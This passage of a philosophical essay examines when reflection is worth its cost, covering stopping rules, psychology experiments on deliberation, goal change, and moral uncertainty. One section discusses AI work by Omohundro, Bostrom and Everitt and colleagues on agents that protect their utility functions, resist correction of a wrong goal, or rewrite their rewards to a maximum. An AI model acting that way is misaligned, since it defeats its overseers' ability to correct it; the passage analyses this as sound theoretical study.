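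Reasonable stopping rules can produce behaviour that looks like prejudice. Halpern and Pass mention that when Harvard offered its professors new health plans, older professors, who already had a plan, joined the new ones much less often than recently hired colleagues. Someone who is fairly happy with her plan may rationally decide that studying the alternatives isn't worth the effort.

Some polarization can arise because people stop reading at different points. Suppose two people read the same series of reports, each of which doubles the odds for or against a claim, and each person stops when she is at least 8/9 sure that the claim is true or that it is false. One begins with a credence of 2/3 in the claim and the other with 1/3. The first two reports support the claim and the next four oppose it. The first person stops after two reports, 8/9 sure that the claim is true. The second reads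 all six and finishes 8/9 sure that it is false. Neither has misread anything or favoured her own side. If reading takes enough time or effort, each may have been right to stop when she did, given what she believed at the time.

### Considerations nobody has thought of yet

So far the agent has been able to list what her thinking might show. But some of the most useful thoughts are about possibilities she has never considered. The donor may not have thought that the new programme might hire nurses away from the only clinic in the region. She can't assign a probability to this before she thinks of it, so she can't include it when she estimates the value of thinking.

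She can still have beliefs about what a better thinker would conclude. The essay *Whose expected value?* mentions a principle that Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson discussed in 2021, called Awareness Reflection. It tells an agent to defer to a version of herself who has conceived of more possibilities. The essay proposes going further and deferring to an ideal version, who has the same evidence but is a vastly more powerful reasoner. If E is the agent's own expectation and E* is the ideal agent's, which she doesn't know, then Ideal Reflection requires that, for any two quantities X and Y:

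E(X) > E(Y) if and only if E(E*(X)) > E(E*(Y))

In other words, the donor should expect more good from one charity than from another exactly when she expects the ideal agent to do the same. This resembles the fact behind the value-of-information theorem, that an agent's present expectation is the average of the expectations she might have after getting new evidence. Here, though, the evidence stays the same and only the reasoning improves.

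The principle concerns what she should believe, but it also suggests a way to estimate the value of further thought. Suppose the donor values the new charity at 4 and the established one at 5, and expects the ideal agent's value for the new charity to be 4 on average. If she thinks the ideal agent would value it at 3 or 5, she has little reason to go on thinking. If she thinks 12 and −4 are equally likely, knowing the ideal agent's verdict would raise the expected value of her choice from 5 to 8.5. She doesn't need to know which considerations would lead to that verdict. She could estimate the spread from experience, for instance from how often considerations nobody had thought of have overturned judgements like hers.

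This is easier with retirement savings, where there are many past cases, than with the effects of a gift on the distant future. According to the essay, people who took the principle seriously might become far more uncertain about the effects of what they do, and perhaps their beliefs should be so indeterminate that they have no idea which act is better. If the donor can say only that the ideal agent would value the new charity somewhere between −50 and 50, she can't use Ideal Reflection to decide where to give.

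It is also unclear who the ideal agent is. For example, someone would have to specify how this agent chooses its starting probabilities, and according to the essay, there may be no uniquely correct process of reflection for settling such questions. One reader commented that the principle doesn't specify what to value.

### What happens when people think harder

The agent in the table should think if her chance of reaching the wrong conclusion is less than a third. Whether people should do the same depends on how often thinking leads them to the wrong conclusion, which experiments would need to measure.

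In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Some of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. Their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.11 with the rankings of expert tasters, compared with 0.55 for the other students. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons for choosing college courses also made choices that agreed less with expert opinion.

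This may be because people think of reasons that are easy to put into words and then adjust their preferences to fit them. Ambardekar, in *On the Epistemic Value of Reflection*, describes an earlier experiment by Wilson and Richard Nisbett in which people judged the quality of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the stockings at the right-hand end four times as often as those at the left. When asked why, they mentioned the knit or the workmanship, but never the position.

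The jam experiment was small, and its measure of quality is open to question because someone can reasonably like a jam that experts dislike. The results are therefore better evidence that analysing one's reasons changes one's preferences than that it makes them worse.

Some psychologists went further and claimed that people choose better among complicated options when they are distracted from thinking consciously about them. Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested this in *On Making the Right Choice* (2015). In the usual experiment, people read about several cars or apartments and choose one, either after deliberating or after doing an unrelated task. The new study had 399 participants and used the conditions thought most favorable to the effect, but distraction gave no advantage. A meta-analysis of the earlier experiments showed that the positive results came from studies with small samples.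 So there is no good reason to expect the donor to choose better if she is distracted.

Training people in how to think has had better results. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Welton Chang and colleagues, 2016) reports on four years of forecasting tournaments in which volunteers estimated the probability of political events around the world. Some received less than an hour of training in methods such as comparing an event with similar past events and reviewing their forecasts afterwards. Their forecasts were 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than those of untrained volunteers, on a standard score that penalizes confident mistakes, and the improvement recurred from year to year. However, the training combined several pieces of advice, so it is hard to know which helped.

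In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019), Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge tested whether people apply such lessons when nobody reminds them to. They gave 290 graduate students one session of training against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. The students also solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and their course schedules determined which came first. Those trained before the case were less likely to choose the option that corresponded to the disastrous launch. This is encouraging, but the study tested only a single decision, and course schedules are less reliable than random assignment for making two groups alike.

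Both kinds of training gave people something specific to check. The students in the jam study were only asked for reasons, which may be why they gained so little from giving them.

### Clever people and partisan questions

Reflection might be most harmful when people use it to defend a conclusion they have already reached. In the best-known study of this, *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan and colleagues showed about 1,100 American adults a table of invented figures that was easy to misread. They told some participants that the table came from a trial of a skin cream, and others that it compared crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers read the skin-cream table more accurately. With the gun table, their ability helped them mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so political division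 over what the table showed was greatest among the most numerate people.

Byrd (2022), in *Bounded Reflectivism and Epistemic Identity*, treats this as evidence that reflection can make reasoning worse, but cites later work on both sides. One of those studies, a preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues (2021), didn't clearly reproduce the finding that partisan bias increases with numeracy. Even if the finding is right, numeracy is an ability, and the original experiment compared people who had more of it with people who had less. It didn't ask anyone to think again.

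The same caution applies to most of the evidence that reflection helps. Many studies use the Cognitive Reflection Test. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Byrd reports two studies with more than 800 participants, in which people who did well on such tests were better at recognizing fake news, even when it favoured their own party. But in other studies, with more than a thousand people, the test scores made no difference to people's tendency to believe a false statement after seeing it repeatedly. When researchers ask people to think aloud, they find that some get the right answers immediately, so a high score doesn't always show that someone reflected.

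A 2020 experiment by Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook is more informative because its participants reconsidered their own first judgements of news headlines. Byrd reports that they became better at distinguishing real news from fake, but they still rated headlines that suited their politics as more accurate than those that didn't.

Byrd's explanation is that people treat some beliefs, such as religious or political ones, as part of who they are. On his model, reflection begins when something makes a person doubt her first response, or when the task is new or important. She then looks for alternatives. If she finds only one option, which is usually the answer she started with, she tends to rationalize it. If she finds several, she can compare them and may change her mind. Attachment to a belief can influence every stage, including which alternatives come to mind and how strictly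 she judges them.

This fits the experiments fairly well. Most people don't care whether a ball costs 5 cents or 10, so they lose nothing by being wrong, while the subjects with the table about guns had a side to defend. It also fits the training against confirmation bias, which is meant to make people consider more than one option. The donor should therefore worry less about her arithmetic than about her judgment of a charity whose founder is her friend. She can check a sum alone, but if she reflects on her friend's merits, she may only find better arguments for a gift she has already decided to make.

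Byrd suggests that people who disagree should appeal to an identity they share, for example by asking what they should think as scientists. In one experiment he cites, researchers told American Republicans that most of their party accepted global warming and was acting on it. These Republicans became more likely to accept it themselves than people asked to be even-handed. The effect was small, and they seem at least as likely to have been following their party as reasoning better. More generally, Byrd advises using reflection where its benefits have reliably outweighed its drawbacks.

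### Reflecting with other people

Ambardekar argues that sceptics about reflection have mostly studied people thinking alone. Hilary Kornblith, for example, concludes from the psychological evidence that reflecting on our beliefs rarely makes them more reliable. It often leaves them unchanged and may make us more confident in our mistakes. Ambardekar accepts this evidence for the sake of argument, but replies that people are much better at finding faults in others' arguments than in their own.

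In a 2016 study, Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues showed people their own earlier arguments but presented them as somebody else's. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected their own arguments, and they were more likely to do so if the arguments were invalid. So they could see what was wrong with their reasoning, but hadn't done so when they first gave the arguments.

Groups can do very well on puzzles. Ambardekar cites a report that 83 per cent of people who answer three questions like the bat-and-ball problem alone get at least one wrong, and about a third get all three wrong. Groups of three or more reportedly got none wrong, a remarkable result that it would be good to see confirmed under strict conditions. In puzzles of this kind, one person who sees the answer can usually prove it to the others. Ambardekar adds that a group sometimes reaches a right answer that no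 member had at first.

Most practical questions don't have answers that one person can prove to another. For these questions, Ambardekar puts more weight on differences in how people approach a problem. In one of his examples, residents, police officers, engineers and accountants in New Haven met to discuss repeated muggings in one neighbourhood. They first considered posting a police car on the corner but ended up putting solar lamps on a bridge, apparently with great success. This is only one case, though, and nobody knows what the police would have come up with on their own.

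Ambardekar reports that moderate ideological differences seem to help a discussion, but deep ones can lead people to see each other as irrational or immoral. He also mentions the "backfire effect", in which people become more certain of a belief when someone presents evidence against it, though this seems to be rare. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants and found none that produced it.

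Ambardekar claims only that reflecting with others is better in several respects than reflecting alone, not that it is reliable overall. Reflecting with others also takes up their time. The donor could ask a friend to look for mistakes in her calculation before she tells him which charity she prefers. If he finds the mistake in the attendance figure, she can check his correction herself in a minute, whether or not she trusts his judgement about anything else.

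## Judging a change of goals by the goals one has now

A friend who corrects the donor's arithmetic improves an estimate she was already trying to make. If he persuades her to care about fish instead of children, she will choose by a different standard. The theorem about free information doesn't cover this change, because it assumes her utilities stay fixed.

Suppose an agent can fund project X or project Y. By her present goals, X is worth 10 and Y is worth 4, so she means to fund X. She could first spend an evening reflecting on her goals, and she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she would then fund Y. Judged by the goals she has now, the evening is worth

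0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2,

which is less than the 10 she gets by funding X at once. She would do better to go to the cinema.

Now suppose the 30 per cent is her chance of discovering that Y is really worth 20. The evening is then worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13,

and she should reflect.

Somebody watching her couldn't tell the two cases apart, because in both she thinks for an evening and then has a 30 per cent chance of funding Y. The verdicts differ because she defers to her later view as better informed only in the second case. In the first, she expects to want Y more but doesn't expect to learn anything about it.

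Her present estimates can help her tell which case she is in. If she thinks reflection has a 0.3 chance of showing that Y is worth 20 and a 0.7 chance of showing that it is worth 4, her estimate of Y should already be 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 4 = 8.8. She still prefers X, but only narrowly. If she is instead certain that Y is worth 4, she can't expect to discover that it is worth 20. If she still expects to prefer Y by the end of the evening, she must be expecting either a mistake or a change in what she wants.

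Often she won't be sure whether a switch to Y would be a discovery. If p is her credence that it would be, the evening is worth 8.2 + 4.8p, so she should reflect if p is above 0.375.

If she is afraid her goals will change, she can send X the money before she starts. The evening then does neither harm nor good by her present goals. She can't rely on Savage's remark that a person is free to ignore what she has observed, because once her goals have changed, she will no longer see a reason to ignore the new ones, even though she is free to.

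### Better knowledge, same goals

The first calculation underlies a well-known argument about artificial intelligence. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced systems will try to improve themselves and that almost all of them will protect their utility functions from modification. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave a version that also applies to people. An agent is more likely to pursue its present final goals in the future if it still has them, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. For most purposes it also has an instrumental reason to want information, so it should keep revising its opinions about means while leaving its final goals alone.

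The two aims can conflict, because studying may change what the agent wants. Suppose a year at university would teach our agent to get 12 from project X instead of 10, but there is a chance c that she would come back wanting to fund Y, which is still worth 4 by her present goals. By those goals, the year has an expected value of 12(1 − c) + 4c = 12 − 8c, so she should go only if c is below a quarter.

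Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on the goals being sensible. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about future pain in the normal way, unless it will happen on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone. But on Sunday he would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, and claims only that the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning.

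Suppose an hour's reflection would cure him. He would then choose the slight ache, which is worse by the standard he has on Sunday. If he uses that standard to decide whether to reflect, he should refuse. So a person whose goals badly need examining may have a strong reason, by those same goals, not to examine them.

Bostrom lists four kinds of exception to the policy of preserving one's goals. Other people may be able to see an agent's goals, and an agent that visibly values keeping its word for its own sake will be offered bargains that others miss. Other people may also have preferences about the agent's goals, which it may have reason to satisfy or frustrate. The agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Finally, part of its utility function may not be worth the resources needed to store it. If that part would affect a choice only once in a million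 lifetimes, and would then change the outcome by 1,000 units of utility, it is worth 0.001 units per lifetime, and the agent should delete it if storing it takes resources worth more than that.

Bostrom mentions a stranger reason to change goals, which applies to agents that use evidential decision theory. Such an agent may believe that others like it exist elsewhere and that its own choice is evidence of theirs. It might then adopt a final goal of helping them, because this would be evidence that they had adopted a goal of helping it. Bostrom points out that it could get the same result by acting as if it had the goal.

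### Agents that can rewrite themselves

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when an agent that could change its goals at will would do so. At each step, the agent in their model chooses an ordinary action and the utility function it will use at the next step. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less than earlier ones. What the agent does depends on how it calculates the value of a plan, and Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of calculating it.

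| Type of agent | Whose utilities it uses for the future | Whose choices it predicts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Those it will have then | Those of its present or its changed self | Adopts goals that anything satisfies |
| Ignorant | Those it has now | Those of its present self | Is indifferent to changing itself |
| Realistic | Those it has now | Those of its changed self | Makes only harmless changes |

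One example is a chess program that gets a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives the maximum score of 1 at every step, whatever happens. For a hedonistic program, this is an optimal plan. If each step counts for nine tenths as much as the one before, the highest possible total is 10, and the program gets all of it without winning a game. An ignorant program may damage itself by accident, because it wrongly assumes that it will go on playing as it does now. A realistic program predicts that it would stop trying to win after the change, which is a loss according to its present utility function, so it leaves that function alone.

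The hedonistic calculation shows that there is also a bad way to arrive at 13 for the evening of reflection. Suppose the agent learns nothing about Y, but would come to want it so much that she rated it at 20. If she calculates utility using whatever goals she will have at the time, she gets 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13, as before. But by the same reasoning, she would do better to take a pill that made her rate every outcome at 1,000. The figure of 13 is a reason to reflect only if the 20 is an estimate of something she already cares about.

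To prove the result for the realistic agent, suppose it considers becoming a successor that would act worse, by the agent's present utilities, in some situation that might arise. The successor can't make up for this elsewhere, because the agent already acts optimally in every situation. Since the agent gives each possible observation some probability, choosing the successor has a strictly lower expected utility than staying as it is. The agent therefore never chooses such a successor, and the same argument applies at each later step. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues removed that condition, so their result covers agents that break ties in any way.

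They remark that it is nearly a tautology that realistic agents do well by their original utilities, since those are exactly what such agents maximise. This is fair, and it limits what we can learn about reflection from the theorem. The theorem shows that an agent who judges the future by her present goals will keep them, but it can't show that she ought to judge the future that way.

The model also leaves out most of Bostrom's exceptions. Everitt and colleagues assume that neither the agent's utilities nor its observations depend on how it modifies itself. The first assumption rules out an agent that wants to be compassionate, and the second rules out other people who respond to the agent's goals.

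Their result implies that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist being corrected. Building an agent that learns what to value doesn't solve this problem if the learning works by changing its utility function, because a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. Judged by its original utilities, learning has the same defect as the evening that was worth 8.2. The remedy is to give the agent a fixed aim that it is uncertain about, so that a lesson about values counts as information, as it does for the agent who might discover that Y is worth 20.

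### Whether dropping a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that an agent has to preserve its goals to be instrumentally rational. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Bostrom's argument relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent that drops a goal doesn't fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

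A critic on the forum LessWrong simplified one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. If she doesn't press it, she paints on the first day, when she has the goal, and doesn't paint on the second, when she no longer has it. She therefore never fails to work on a goal while she has it.

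The critic replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she wants the wall to be blue and can see that it won't be unless she keeps wanting it. Keeping the goal is therefore a necessary means to achieving it. The paper answers that a goal is a special kind of means. It is normally irrational to throw away something one will need later, but an agent that throws away the goal itself will never fail at a goal it still has.

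In another exchange, Southan and a reader disagreed about the case of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She drops the goal on Monday night and refuses a slice on Tuesday. The reader counted this as a failure, because somebody offered her cake and she didn't eat it. Southan did not, because by Tuesday it was no longer her goal. He agreed that keeping a goal usually makes it more likely to be achieved, and that keeping it can be rational. He denied only that instrumental rationality forbids dropping it.

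I think the critics are right about agents who maximise expected utility. Marian's utilities on the first day measure how good she thinks it is for the wall to be blue, and the formula values a blue wall just as highly if she has stopped caring about it by then. Even if the formula did discount it, she would have a reason to press the button. Suppose a blue wall is worth 1 to her if she still wants it and 0 otherwise. Then keeping the goal is worth 1 and dropping it is worth 0. The two options are equally good only if all she wants is to avoid failing at whatever goals she has.

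People want some things only on the condition that they still want them when the time comes. A man who buys a ticket for next month's concert may not mind wasting it if he no longer likes the band by then. But the donor wants the children to be healthy next year whether or not she is still thinking about them.

Southan, Ward and Semler have a point about the narrower requirement that a person's ends and means fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* separates what an agent has reason to do from what would make her attitudes coherent. Someone who intends to paint the wall but won't buy paint is incoherent, and on a common view she can fix this either by buying paint or by giving up the plan. If she can satisfy the requirement by giving up her goal, the requirement can't forbid her to give it up. To conclude that she should protect her goals, Bostrom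 needs the stronger claim that she has reason to bring about what she now wants. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin makes the related point that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal.

Southan also allows that an agent may have other reasons to keep its goals. It might believe it would act wrongly without them, or its well-being might depend on them. These are reasons to have particular goals, so they could equally be reasons to change a bad one.

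### Goals worth acquiring for their effects

The agent with two projects loses by changing her goals because the change would only affect which project she funds. But a change of goals can have other effects, and sometimes these are good enough, by her present goals, to make the change worthwhile.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit gives an example he calls Schelling's answer to armed robbery, after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man has called the police, but they will take some time to arrive. If he opens the safe, the robber may kill the whole family anyway so that nobody can identify him. The man takes a drug that makes him completely irrational for a short time. He tells the robber that he loves his children and so wants him to kill them. When the robber hurts him, he asks for more. Because threats no longer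 work on the man, the robber's best plan is to leave.

It was rational for the man to take the drug, although nothing he does under its influence is rational. The drug stops his goals from guiding what he does, but it doesn't replace them, because he still claims to love his children. A drug that changed his goals, so that he cared only about his gold, would have worked about as well.

In another of Parfit's cases, a man's car breaks down in the desert, and the only other driver offers to take him home for a reward, which he can pay only when they get there. He cares about nothing but his own interests and can't tell a convincing lie. Suppose getting home is worth 100 to him and the reward would cost him 10. He knows that once he is home he will have no reason to pay, so he can't sincerely promise to pay. The driver sees this and leaves him in the desert. If he could make himself want to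 keep promises for their own sake, he would get home and pay the reward, an outcome worth 90 by the selfish goals he has now.

John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), doubts that this kind of change makes sense. He suspects that an agent who adopts new goals to please its partners would really keep the old ones and only pretend to have the new ones. Pretending would be the better plan if it worked, because the selfish man could promise, go home and keep the 10. But he can't lie convincingly, so pretending doesn't help him. The more easily other people can see an agent's goals, the stronger its reason to actually change them, and if nobody can see them, it has no such reason.

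A goal can have useful effects even if nobody else is watching. Parfit describes Kate, a writer who believes that the best life for her is the happiest one. She most wants her books to be as good as possible, so she works until she collapses and is then depressed for a while. She would be happier if she worked less, but she could bring herself to do that only if she cared much less about her books. Her work would then bore her, and she would be less happy than she is now. By her own theory of what is good for her, she should keep this desire even though it often leads her to act against her interests.

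Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating if people who try to achieve the aims it gives them achieve those aims less well as a result. He calls it self-effacing if it implies that people should stop believing it. Kate's theory is indirectly self-defeating for her, but she needn't give it up. It would be self-effacing if her happiness also required her to believe that good books matter more than happiness. Neither feature shows that a theory is false. Parfit thinks a true theory could be self-effacing, for example if someone threatened to torture everyone who believed it.

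Peter Railton made a similar point about consequentialism in ethics in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). His character Juan lives in a different city from his wife, Linda, and flies out for an extra visit when she sounds depressed. Railton allows that Juan might do more good by giving the fare to a charity that digs wells. But to be someone who wouldn't go, Juan would have to weigh his marriage against other uses of his time and money, which might make him a worse husband and lead him to do less good over his life. Someone who wants the best outcomes may therefore have reason to form attachments that he doesn't keep weighing against the alternatives.

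Railton calls a person like this a sophisticated consequentialist. Such a person doesn't usually think about total good when he acts, but he would change his way of life if he came to believe it was indefensible. Danaher's suspicion is partly right, because Juan's concern for the general good does limit how he lives, even when he isn't thinking about it. But he still loves Linda for her own sake.

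These examples start with someone who has a definite final goal and gains by acquiring another. Harry Frankfurt, in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992), asked what happens to a person who has none. He would have no reason to do one thing rather than another, since nothing could be useful to him without an end to serve. He would be bored, and his activity would be pointless. Frankfurt concludes that having final ends is itself useful, and that in adopting one we can reasonably consider what our lives would be like if we pursued it. A fine goal that we could reach within hours might be a poor one to live by. The hedonistic chess program is an extreme case of a goal that is too easy, because any move satisfies it and the program has nothing left to work out.

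David Schmidtz, in *Choosing Ends* (1994), describes how a person can set out to acquire a final end, a goal she pursues for its own sake. Someone may want to settle on a career before she knows which. She does this by coming to care about medicine, say, and may then care about healing people for its own sake. Schmidtz calls a goal like settling on a career maieutic, from the Greek for midwifery, because a person achieves it by coming to have other goals. Her wish to find a career explains why it was rational for her to look for something to care about, but once she is a doctor, her reason for treating patients doesn't have to be that she wants a career.

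People sometimes change their final goals willingly, and Bostrom gives the decision to have a child as an example. A woman who doesn't much like children may expect to love her own child for its own sake. She may already want to become someone who cares about another person in that way, or she may want the life of a parent and accept the new goal as part of it. Either way, her present goals can give her a reason to acquire a new one.

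### Reflecting or taking a pill

All these people have reasons to change their goals, but it is less clear that they have reasons to reflect on them. The man facing the robber gains nothing by asking what is worth wanting. He needs to become unmoved by threats within the next minute, and a drug can do that. If the man in the desert could choose between a pill that would certainly make him value promises and a night of thought that had a 60 per cent chance of doing so, the pill would be worth 90 to him and the night of thought 54. He might reflect well and conclude that promises matter less than people suppose, in which case he would be left in the desert.

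In each case, we can ask whether the agent would be just as satisfied with a pill that changed his goals. If so, his reason for reflecting is a reason to engineer his goals, and reflection is at best one way to do that. It may be a bad way, since someone who reflects honestly can't decide beforehand what he will conclude. He does need to think about which pill to take, but he can do this by predicting how different goals would affect his life. This is a question of fact, so the case for epistemic reflection already covers it.

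Kate and Juan need even less reflection. They already have the goals that are useful to them, and more reflection could do harm. If Juan often asked himself whether his marriage was the best use of his resources, he might damage what makes it valuable. Railton's condition requires some reflection, because Juan has to notice if his way of life stops being defensible. But he only has to check occasionally whether his attachments still serve the general good, not whether the general good is the right thing to want.

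Frankfurt and Schmidtz come closest to justifying reflection, because a person may be unable to care about something just because caring would be useful. The philosopher Gregory Kavka illustrated a similar difficulty in 1983. In his example, someone is offered a million dollars to intend, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next day. The toxin would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money depends only on the intention, and will be paid or withheld before it is time to drink. It is hard to see how anyone who understood this could form the intention, since he would have no reason to drink when the time came. In the same way, someone who wants a cause to live for may find that she can't adopt one unless she thinks it is worth living for. She then has a practical reason to consider what is worthwhile, and only sincere reflection will work.

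Even so, sincere devotion to a worthless cause would serve her purpose, as long as it kept her busy and she never found out it was worthless. A pill that produced the conviction would serve it just as well, unless she also wants the conviction to be true. If she does, her present goals already include finding out what is worthwhile. Like the agent who might discover that Y is worth 20, she then has a reason to reflect that comes from that goal and not from the usefulness of having an end.

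### Giving past and future values some weight

So far the agent has judged every change by the goals she has when she decides. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that she also consider her past and future values. He treats her a little like a group whose members disagree. For each way her life might go, she takes a weighted sum of its utilities according to her values at each time. She then chooses the act with the highest expected total. In one of his examples, someone choosing a career expects that joining the police would make her care more about conformity than she does now.

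We can apply this to the evening of reflection. Suppose that if the agent's goals change, X will be worth 4 by her new ones and Y will be worth 16. She will then fund Y, which is worth 4 by her present goals. If she gives her later values a weight w and her present ones the rest, this outcome is worth

4(1 − w) + 16w = 4 + 12w.

If her goals don't change, she funds X, which is worth 10 by her values at both times. So the evening is worth taking if w is above a half, and at exactly a half it makes no difference. If she gives her later values no weight, she gets the original answer of 8.2.

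This helps the man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays. Suppose he will judge the agony on Tuesday to be 100 times as bad as the slight ache, but on Sunday he counts it for nothing. He should choose the ache if he gives Tuesday's values a weight of more than one in a hundred. He can give them that weight because he will be the one who suffers and he will mind, without deciding that his attitude on Sunday is irrational.

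Pettigrew suggests that a person's past values may also have some claim on her if she made sacrifices for the sake of a goal and now benefits from them. Suppose our agent's goals have already changed. She used to value X at 10 and Y at 4, and she now values X at 4 and Y at 16. She should fund X only if she gives her old goals a weight of more than two thirds. Her old goals are more likely to affect her decision when her present preference is weaker.

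The results depend on comparing utilities at different times. The unit for each set of utilities is arbitrary on its own, so we could double all the numbers for her later goals without changing any choice she would make by them. But Y would then be worth 32 by those goals, and she would need to give them a weight of only about 0.21 to make the evening worthwhile. Economists have the same difficulty when they add up the utilities of different people. Pettigrew argues that we can compare a person's values at different times, but he leaves the person much freedom in choosing the weights.

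If she weights her future values heavily, she also has some of the hedonistic agent's motive to become easy to please. Suppose a pill would make her later self value everything at 100. If she weights her present and future values equally, taking the pill and then funding Y is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 100 = 52, far more than anything she could achieve by reflecting. She needs some reason to give such values less weight or to scale them down.

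On Pettigrew's view, an agent's later values count because they will be hers, whether or not she acquires them by learning. If she expected to discover that Y was worth 20, she would use that better estimate rather than average it with her present one. But if she expected a cult to convert her, she would have to give the convert's values some weight too, unless she could explain why they deserved less weight than values she had reached by thinking carefully.

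## Learning which goals are right

An agent can discover that project Y is worth 20 only if there is a fact about how much it is worth. The donor funds children's health because she believes it is good, and she may also believe that some aims are better than others regardless of what anyone wants. If so, she can be unsure which aims are correct, just as she is unsure whether the new programme works, and reflection might help her find out.

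*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) uses the term "moral uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about moral or evaluative matters rather than about ordinary facts. In the book's example, Alice has £20 and could spend it on a pleasant meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows everything relevant about the meal and the nets, but she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers.

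They think most of us should be unsure about such questions, because ethics is difficult and equally thoughtful people disagree. People are also generally overconfident. In studies of factual questions, people who say they are 98 per cent sure are wrong about 30 per cent of the time. Nobody can score moral opinions this way, but it would be surprising if people weren't overconfident about them too.

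This picture treats moral opinions as beliefs, which not all philosophers accept. Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes such as approval. MacAskill and colleagues argue that non-cognitivists find it very hard to explain moral uncertainty. If the donor's hesitation between children and fish is only a conflict between two desires, she isn't uncertain about any fact, and no information could settle her hesitation.

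### Averaging over moral theories

Suppose that moral theories can measure how strong the reasons for an act are. MacAskill and colleagues call this strength the act's choiceworthiness. An act's expected choiceworthiness is the average of its choiceworthiness according to each theory, weighted by the agent's credence in that theory:

EC(A) = Σ over theories T of p(T) × (choiceworthiness of A according to T)

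They recommend choosing the act with the highest expected choiceworthiness whenever the theories allow the calculation. To show why some such rule is needed, they describe a doctor, Susan, who has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a woman called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. The whole dose would either save Anne but leave her with a disability, at a welfare of 50, or cure Charlotte completely, at a welfare of 100. If Susan splits the dose, both will live at a welfare of 49. She thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

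| | Chimpanzees don't count (0.5) | Chimpanzees count fully (0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the dose | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the dose is slightly wrong on either view, so Susan can be certain that it isn't the best act. It still seems the sensible choice, because each alternative might be seriously wrong.

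### What an answer is worth

If the donor can average over moral theories, she can also calculate the value of finding out which theory is true. MacAskill and colleagues define moral information to include any argument, experience or intuition that ought to change a person's credence in a fundamental moral claim.

Their main example is the leader of a foundation with $10 million to give. A malaria charity can provide a year of healthy life for every $100, so the grant would buy 100,000 such years. A campaign against battery cages would instead give 3,800 hens a cage-free life for every $100, or 380 million hens in all. The leader is 99 per cent sure that improving the hens' lives has no value. She has a 1 per cent credence that improving one hen's life is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year, in which case the grant would be worth 3.8 million years. The campaign's expected choiceworthiness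 is therefore 38,000 human years, which is less than the malaria charity's 100,000, so she should fund the charity.

Suppose she could find out for certain whether the hens matter. There is a 99 per cent chance that the answer would change nothing and a 1 per cent chance that she would switch and do 3.7 million years' more good. The expected gain is 0.01 × 3.7 million = 37,000 years, which would cost $3.7 million to buy from the malaria charity. If she has to pay for the answer out of the $10 million, she should pay at most about $2.7 million, because paying also shrinks her grant.

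No source gives certainty on the moral question about hens, so MacAskill and colleagues also consider a fallible one, the philosophical literature. The leader could study it to see which side has the better argument. The value of doing so depends on how often the literature gets such questions right.

| Reliability of the literature | Her credence that hens matter if the literature favours them | Value in years of healthy life |
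|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 37,000 |
| 90% | 8.3% | about 23,000 |
| 75% | 2.9% | about 3,000 |
| 70% | 2.3% | 0 |

She starts out almost sure that hens don't matter, so she would expect most verdicts in their favour to be wrong, even from a fairly reliable literature. But the campaign could do so much good that she would switch to it if her credence that hens matter reached about 2.6 per cent. Studying the literature is worthless to her if it is right less than about 73 per cent of the time.

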